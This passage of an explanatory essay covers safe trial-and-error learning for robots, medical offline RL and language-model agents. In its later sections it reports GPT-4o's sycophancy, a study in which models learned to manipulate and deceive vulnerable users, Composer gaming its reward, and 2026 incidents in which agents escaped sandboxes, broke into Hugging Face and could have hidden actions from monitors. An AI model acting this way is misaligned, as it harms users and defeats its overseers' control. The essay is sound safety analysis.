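4. When the arm is heading for a state it can't recover from, or has got stuck, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, steers it for a few steps and lets go.
5. The program learns from the arm's own attempts, the demonstrations and the corrections together. The operator steps in less often as the arm improves.

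Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. The finished policies succeeded in every test, while policies that only imitated the same amount of human data succeeded 49.7 percent of the time on average. The finished policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6. Some tasks had few tests, however. The arms assembled the whole shelf in 10 out of 10 tests, but a policy with a true success rate of 74 percent would also succeed 10 times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

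If the operator reacts in time, the arm can learn to avoid harm without causing it first. The demonstrations also greatly reduce the number of trials. Unlike the mentor in the theorems on asking for help, this operator watches continuously and decides when to step in, so the arm doesn't have to detect when it needs help.

That arrangement takes a lot of human attention. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely anyone can train robots under constant supervision, and propose a system that supplies corrections without a person. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which trains robot hands, keeps the person but helps the robot learn more from each intervention. The robot's model learns to predict the probability that a human would take over, as well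 as movement and reward. A single takeover can then teach the robot to avoid similar situations, so it gradually learns to recognise some harmful actions before it tries them.

Corrections have a drawback similar to that of the soft landing. Luo and colleagues advise operators against long interventions that carry the arm all the way to success. After such an intervention, the learning algorithm overestimates how promising the arm's earlier position was, because the operator did the difficult part.

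### Learning from records without acting

An agent can avoid causing harm during training by not acting at all. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recordings, each containing a situation, the action somebody took, the reward and what happened next. Q-learning can learn from these recordings just as it does from live experience.

Learning from recorded data is attractive in robotics partly because collecting new data is expensive. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes QT-Opt, an early system that learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real grasps. Later learners can reuse such data if it is recorded. *Physical AI* (2026) describes building a dataset from demonstrations, successful and failed attempts, and human corrections that developers have already collected.

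Offline learning has trouble with actions the recordings don't contain. Suppose a neural network trained on safe trips estimates that going east from the gate is worth 15. A robot that could act would go east, fall and correct the estimate. An offline learner can't try the action, so the error remains. Because Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to select actions whose values it has overestimated. Conservative Q-learning counters this by lowering the estimates for actions that the recordings don't support.

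Medicine seems especially well suited to learning from recorded data. Nobody could let an untrained agent try random doses on patients, but hospitals hold records of many treatments and their results. Those records include deaths, the kind of severe outcome that recordings of safe driving or walking usually lack.

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and co-workers described the AI Clinician, which learned from intensive-care records to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each four-hour period, it chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. Its reward was native because it depended on whether the patient survived. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses similar to those the AI Clinician recommended.

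Those patients might have been less ill to begin with, so the result is less encouraging than it sounds. Off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a new policy would do from records of an old one, is the weak point of this approach. In an invented example that shows why, doctors choose between a high and a low dose for 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Survived on the high dose | Survived on the low dose |
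|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 54 of 90 (60%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Less ill | 10 of 10 (100%) | 729 of 810 (90%) |
| All | 64 of 100 (64%) | 774 of 900 (86%) |

The high dose is better for both groups, yet it looks much worse overall because the doctors gave it mostly to very ill patients. If the records don't include how ill each patient was, an offline learner will pick the low dose.

If the records do include severity, we can correct for it by importance sampling. Each patient counts in proportion to

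weight = probability that the new policy takes the recorded action ÷ probability that the doctors took it

Suppose the new policy always gives the high dose. Doctors gave it to half of the very ill patients, so each patient who got it counts 1 ÷ ½ = 2 times. They gave it to only 10 of the 820 less ill patients, so each of those 10 counts 82 times. Of the patients who got the high dose, 54 very ill and all 10 less ill patients survived, so the estimated number of survivors is 54 × 2 + 10 × 82 = 928 out of 1,000, or 92.8 percent, which is what the table implies. But 82 of those 92.8 percentage points come from just ten patients. If one of them had died, the estimate would be 84.6 percent, barely above the 83.8 percent who survived under the doctors' own choices.

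Treatment usually involves many decisions, and their weights multiply. Suppose that at each decision, doctors independently have a 50% chance of making the choice the new policy would make. After 10 decisions, about 1 patient in 1,000 has had the whole recommended course, so 10,000 records contain about ten useful patients. A decision every four hours for three days makes 18 decisions, which lowers the figure to 1 in 262,144, and the hospital probably has no such patient. Some estimators waste less data, but they require more assumptions about how patients respond, and nobody can check those assumptions fully without treating someone.

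With offline learning, an agent can therefore learn that an action is bad without taking it, as long as someone else has taken it and the records include their reasons. We can learn little this way about a treatment that doctors never use. Off-policy evaluation matters less for robots, because engineers can test a new grasping policy directly on the arm.

### Judging behaviour that hasn't happened

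People know that a fall down the stairs is bad without having to see their own robot fall. ReQueST, a method that Siddharth Reddy and co-workers from Berkeley and DeepMind proposed in 2019, puts that knowledge into the reward before the agent acts:

1. From recordings, a neural network learns to predict what follows each action, as in the learned simulators of the last section.
2. A program uses this network to generate short imaginary episodes. It looks for behaviour that the current reward model rates very high or very low, behaviour that several reward models disagree about, and behaviour unlike anything it has shown before.
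3. A person watches the episodes and labels what happens in them as good, bad or neutral.
4. The reward models learn from these labels, and the program generates new episodes.
5. Once the reward models are good enough, the agent uses them to plan its actions in the real environment.

The search in step 2 matters because a person who watched only typical behaviour might never see the reward model's mistakes. If the model wrongly rates the stairwell highly, the program will soon produce an episode in which the robot rolls into it, and the person can reject that episode.

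In 2022, Matthew Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind tested ReQueST in a simulated 3D world, where an agent with a first-person view collects objects. Human contractors supplied the safe recordings and the judgements. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as an agent trained with standard reinforcement learning.

ReQueST drops the assumption that an agent must take an action to learn that it is bad. It depends on the imaginary episodes being realistic. Safe recordings contain no accidents, so Singh's learned models of a walking robot almost never predicted a fall, and a person can't label a fall as bad if the model doesn't generate one.

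The method also gives up native rewards during training, since the person judges behaviour before it has had any consequences. Silver and Sutton's objection to human prejudgement therefore applies in full. This hardly matters for keeping a robot out of a stairwell, because people judge that danger well, but it would matter more for choosing a drug, whose effects are harder to judge in advance.

### Robots that practised in 2025 and 2026

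Most robots that companies now train on real hardware start from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model first learns by imitating people. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence then improves such a model through practice.

The robot attempts a task, and human raters label the attempt a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for each step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. A second network, separate from the model that chooses the robot's actions, learns to predict the remaining reward, which amounts to predicting how long success will take. The program uses these predictions to mark each recorded action as better or worse than a threshold, then trains the model on all the actions with their marks. When the robot is in use, the program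 prompts the model for an action of the better kind, so the model can learn from failures without copying them.

Physical Intelligence updates the model between batches of attempts, so this is offline learning with fresh recordings each time. An expert watches some attempts and takes over to prevent serious failures, and the program marks the expert's corrections as good. Humanoid's June 2026 post *KinetIQ Ascend* describes training around the clock, with a reward for success and small penalties for errors such as a missed grasp.

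All the figures below are the companies' own.

| Company and task | Real practice | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, fold T-shirts and shorts | 2 rounds of 300 attempts | Over 90% success; 50% more items per hour |
| Physical Intelligence, assemble boxes | 2 rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with human corrections | About 90% success at folding and labelling; twice as many per hour |
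| Physical Intelligence, fold one T-shirt collar up | 2 rounds of 600 attempts | 97% success |
| Humanoid, feed steel rings to a machine | About 5 days | 291 to 412 rings per hour |
| Humanoid, hand a bottle to a person | About 3 days | 80% to 98% success |
| Humanoid, lift a tote with both arms | About 4 days | 78% to 99% success |

At the task's limit of 200 seconds each, the 600 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts would take about 33 hours of robot time. OpenAI's simulated hand needed around 100 years of experience, though it started without any demonstrations. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence also reported attaching a small trainable policy to its large model, which made the most precise stages of four tasks up to three times faster after minutes or hours of practice. University groups work on similar problems. *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, 2025) introduces the RL-100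 system and argues that, because nobody wants a helper who breaks three plates while washing up, robots should be reliable and quick enough to use.

Humanoid limits the damage from failures mechanically. The arm gives way when it meets unexpected resistance, and a sensor at the wrist stops the robot if the force passes a safe threshold. The robot then backs away by replaying its recent commands in reverse. Because a stop ends the attempt and loses the reward, the robot learns to avoid stops, which became less frequent during training.

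Humanoid also found that a rising reward can be misleading when conditions change. In one run the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. The company had kept the original policy running on about a tenth of attempts, and that policy's reward rose just as much. The task had become easier, and training had not improved the policy. Humanoid's published gains all come from comparisons of this kind, which makes them more believable than before-and-after figures.

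The company's forecast is weaker. It says more robot time alone should raise success to its target of 99.9 percent, because the real training curve has so far followed a simulated one that reaches 100 percent. At 98.9 percent success, the tote robot fails 11 times in 1,000 attempts, and the target allows only one failure. But the remaining failures may well come from events the simulator leaves out.

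These projects use very little shaping. Luo and colleagues found that designing it for each task was slow and sometimes infeasible. Humanoid adds that a dense reward may need information, such as an object's exact position, that is available in a simulator but not in a real workshop. Demonstrations provide much of the guidance that shaping provides in simulation. A robot that already succeeds on 78 percent of its attempts gets plenty of information from a reward for success.

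These rewards resemble native rewards in that they depend on what happened to a real shirt or tote, and no trainer decides the result in advance. But a rater or a network has to recognise success, and the network is right a little over 95 percent of the time. An agent that practises against such a network for long enough could find the cases where the network is wrong. That may be why Luo and colleagues collect extra examples of the network's errors.

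### Where mistakes are cheap

In these tasks, mistakes do little harm and the robot can try again. A badly folded shirt damages nothing, and a missed grasp wastes a few seconds. Luo and colleagues had the arm push the memory card into its slot without closing the lock, so that it would come out easily for the next attempt. After each attempt, a person or a programmed movement put things back. Physical Intelligence says its system still needs people to do this resetting, provide labels and intervene.

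Most of the robots could also do the job reasonably well before they practised. *ReF-HIL* (2026) begins each of its five real tasks with 20 successful demonstrations, and Physical Intelligence pre-trained its model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Amin and colleagues describe their robot's exploration as largely greedy, meaning that it mostly takes the actions it already estimates to be best, so it refines a skill and seldom tries anything strange.

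Some successes lacked one or another of these advantages, which helps show how much each one matters. In *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (Gupta, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a three-fingered hand learned to move beads and turn a valve overnight with nobody present, and without demonstrations or resets. The system learned its rewards from pictures of success that a person supplied, and a second policy kept moving the objects into unfamiliar positions so that the hand had new situations to practise on. Google's robot learned two of its walks from scratch, although a conventional controller ran its legs. HIL-SERL learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower without human corrections, since the movement was too fast for a person to intervene usefully.

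So a good starting policy and a watchful person are useful but not always necessary. But each of these robots either had something that could stop it in time or had nothing valuable within reach, only objects such as beads and toy blocks that couldn't be damaged much.

Training without resets is harder when the world contains traps. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) removed resets from several simulated tasks, including one where an agent gathers ingredients for a salad. The agent got stuck in corners and rarely earned any reward. It did better when its surroundings changed on their own, because the changes kept putting it in new situations. Such changes wouldn't help a robot stuck at the bottom of a stairwell, and a hospital can't return a patient to an earlier state after a harmful treatment.

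Humanoid plans to let its robots keep learning at customers' sites, where it will have less control. The system will count a failure whenever a supervisor steps in to rescue a robot. A reward based on these failures would come from the robot's real work and take almost no effort to collect, but it would also go up if the robot learned to fail where the supervisor doesn't notice.

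## Language-model agents, user feedback and sandboxes

Humanoid plans to let robots learn at customers' sites, and a company that runs a chatbot can similarly train its model on how millions of people react to its answers. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's reply, and the reward might be 1 when the user clicks a thumbs-up button and −1 when the user clicks a thumbs-down.

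This reward is native to the product, because it depends on what a real user does and no trainer sets its value. Silver and Sutton would accept a user's report as a grounded reward if the user has experienced the results. But people usually rate a reply soon after reading it. A thumbs-up for medical advice mostly reflects how the advice sounded, because the patient hasn't followed it yet.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

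On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said changes to the model's memory and training data may also have contributed.

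A secondary signal with enough weight can change which reply earns the higher reward. Suppose an honest reply gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users' clicks, while a flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks have 30 percent of the weight, the honest reply earns more, 0.71 to 0.62. At 50 percent, the flattering reply earns more, 0.70 to 0.65.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, though none of them tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up clicks, so the test shared a weakness with the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

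OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would bring the reward closer to the real consequences of an answer, but it would also make the reward sparser and so harder to learn from.

### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied what happens when developers train a model mainly on such clicks. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The experiments used 128,000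 opening prompts in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a ticket, when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience soon after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
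| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it appeared again when Williams and colleagues repeated the training on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

These first experiments assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

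An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 80 percent of ordinary users and 20 percent of vulnerable ones. Encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 10 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of vulnerable ones.

| Policy | Ordinary users' thumbs-ups | Vulnerable users' thumbs-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 784 | 4 | 788 |
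| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Because the state includes clues about the user, the model can harm 20 people without losing any reward from the other 980. A company that watched only the average rating would see a small improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This improved scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on the behaviour in therapy conversations. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk users out of the trip instead. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2 percent of users scored the same as the original.

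No real people took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues concede that their set-up for advice on harmful actions was unrealistic. We therefore can't estimate from them how many real users reward harmful replies, but they show that a model can learn during training to identify such users even if they are rare. The GPT-4o update is evidence that real ratings can push a model in the same direction, though OpenAI did not report anything as extreme or as targeted.

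A chatbot can receive a thumbs-up for doing harm, in which case more experience makes it more harmful. The robot in the parcel yard, by contrast, received −10 when it fell, so each fall made another less likely.

### A product that learns every five hours

Live feedback has worked better at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in programming model called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains it on the behaviour of people using the product:

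1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text and code) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model.
3. It tests the new version for any loss of ability.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor reported that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits staying in users' code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

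Cursor also trains Composer in simulated programming environments, but Jackson and colleagues say a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Live training involves real users, so it closes the part of the reality gap that comes from simulating them.

It also led to reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer gave an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. If success earned 1 and failure −1, a real attempt with a 20 percent chance of success would have had an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid command would have earned 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

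Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The simulated cars that could score better by staying parked had a similar incentive. Cursor's monitoring showed the model making fewer and fewer edits, and the company changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. If the reward captures what users want, they write, a model that earns more of it must be better, and each hack amounts to a bug report. But the reward may not capture what users want, and developers can fix a hack only if they notice it. A drop in the number of edits is easy to see on a chart, but an average would not reveal the chatbot that misled 2 percent of its users.

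Cursor can learn this way because most of Composer's errors do little harm. A programmer oversees the work and can reject or undo a bad edit. Cursor usually gets the user's reaction within an hour and can replace a bad version the same day. A mistake would be more harmful if Composer deleted a customer's only copy of some data or introduced a security flaw that nobody noticed. If Composer were rewarded for edits that stay in the code, it would be rewarded for the unnoticed flaw. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours without supervision, which will give users fewer chances to catch an error early.

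### The sandbox as a simulator

For most other training, developers put the model in a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that carries out the model's actions. The sandbox limits what code the model can run and whether its actions can affect anything outside. To teach programming, for example, developers might put a copy of faulty software in the sandbox, ask the model to repair it, and then run tests. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. This outcome reward is a designed one because the tests stand in for a customer who needs working software.

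A sandbox serves the same purpose as the simulated parcel yard. If the model deletes every file or crashes the machine, the developers can start a fresh copy. The reality gap is much smaller than in robotics, because a program in a sandbox runs much as it would anywhere else.

Simulators and sandboxes contain harm in different ways. A simulated robot can't make a real robot fall down real stairs, because its stairwell is only a set of numbers. A sandbox runs real software on a real computer, and the barriers that isolate it are also software. If the model finds a flaw in those barriers, its next action can affect someone else's computer. The realism that makes a sandbox good for training also means that the model's skills will work outside it.

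### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from at least two companies acted outside their sandboxes. Some of the incidents happened in evaluations, which measure what a model can do without changing it, but can reveal habits that earlier training produced. Others happened in training, where the reward changes the model. If a model in training gets an answer by leaving the sandbox and the answer passes the tests, the update makes leaving more likely next time.

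| When | Company | Kind of run | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI | Training | Agents reached the internet and exchanged messages without permission |
| From April, disclosed 30 July | Anthropic | Evaluation | Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations |
| July | OpenAI | Evaluation | Agents broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems |
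| 20 September | OpenAI | Training | A research model gained limited internet access |

The Anthropic evaluations were misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The best documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find weaknesses in software, with fewer safeguards than it uses in public products. Each task required an agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. The *Brief independent investigation* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200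 agents took part in the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, which agrees with OpenAI's account. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer, but they warned in their messages that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

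The rewards for these tasks didn't change the model during the evaluation, but earlier rewards may have contributed to its behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had helped produce the main model involved and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have made the model more likely to do similar things in July.

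The September incident happened during training, after OpenAI expanded its monitoring. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

### What the companies changed

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused frontier training again after the September breach and resumed on 1 October.

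OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web, where they can practise searching and using applications. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company as calling this an "offline world". Anthropic has disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. A stored copy widens the reality gap, because live sites change and respond in ways that saved pages can't. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how well models trained this way will compare with those trained on the live web.

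OpenAI also requires automatic monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI expects staff to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else would encourage this, because an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success has an expected reward of 0.001 if it continues and 0 if it stops. So OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If stopping on a broken task earned 0.2, for example, continuing would have a higher expected reward only if the chance of success were above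 20 percent. But the grader has to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones, or the model may learn to report hard tasks as broken, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of editing.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that it can't yet match their rigour. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed checks. A colleague from outside the team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and then each of several senior reviewers, who are OpenAI's own executives, can veto the run. Training also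 pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

In October, two outside reviewers, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI reported patching the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. By November, OpenAI had concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain its most capable models.

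### Unsafe learning or a faulty sandbox?

One reading of these incidents is that the companies were right to try to keep trial and error away from the real world, but did it badly. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs of agents leaving their test environments. OpenAI hadn't switched on its usual monitoring for the July evaluations, and says its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such tests. Monitoring was on during the September breach, and staff were looking into it within 20 minutes.

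On the other reading, the barrier will keep failing because training rewards models for finding gaps in it. The simulated cars in Tartu learned to drive round a badly drawn stop line because this increased their reward. That kind of fault results in bad driving, but a fault in a sandbox can let the model out. More capable models are also better at finding such faults. During the pause that followed the September breach, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, but they found previously unknown flaws, including ways out of the virtual machines.

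Cutting every connection would solve the problem, but OpenAI says that isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing needs outside access. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by UNN, says researchers might then have to work inside the data centres. He doubts the security benefit would outweigh the drawbacks for a company that did this alone.

Neither reading quite matches the original argument against real trial and error, which is based on the assumption that an agent can't tell which actions are harmful until it tries them. Some of the agents in July wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was unauthorised. A few of these refused to take part, while others went ahead. Such written reasoning may not reveal what drives a model's behaviour, but it suggests that these agents had at least some of the relevant knowledge. The ones that went ahead resemble the robot on the island,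 which received its distance from the water at every step and walked in anyway. The incidents also don't count against native rewards in particular, because the agents were working on tests that people had designed.

The evaluation incidents are mainly evidence about containment, because no reward was changing the agents at the time. The training incidents are better evidence about learning. If rewards in training taught the models to look for ways out, better containment would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI has reported that training reinforced some of this behaviour, but has said only that it may have contributed to the July attack. Researchers could test whether rewards were responsible by training similar models without the suspect ones and checking whether the models still try to get out. The September guidelines call for such experiments after serious incidents, and for companies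 to publish their findings.
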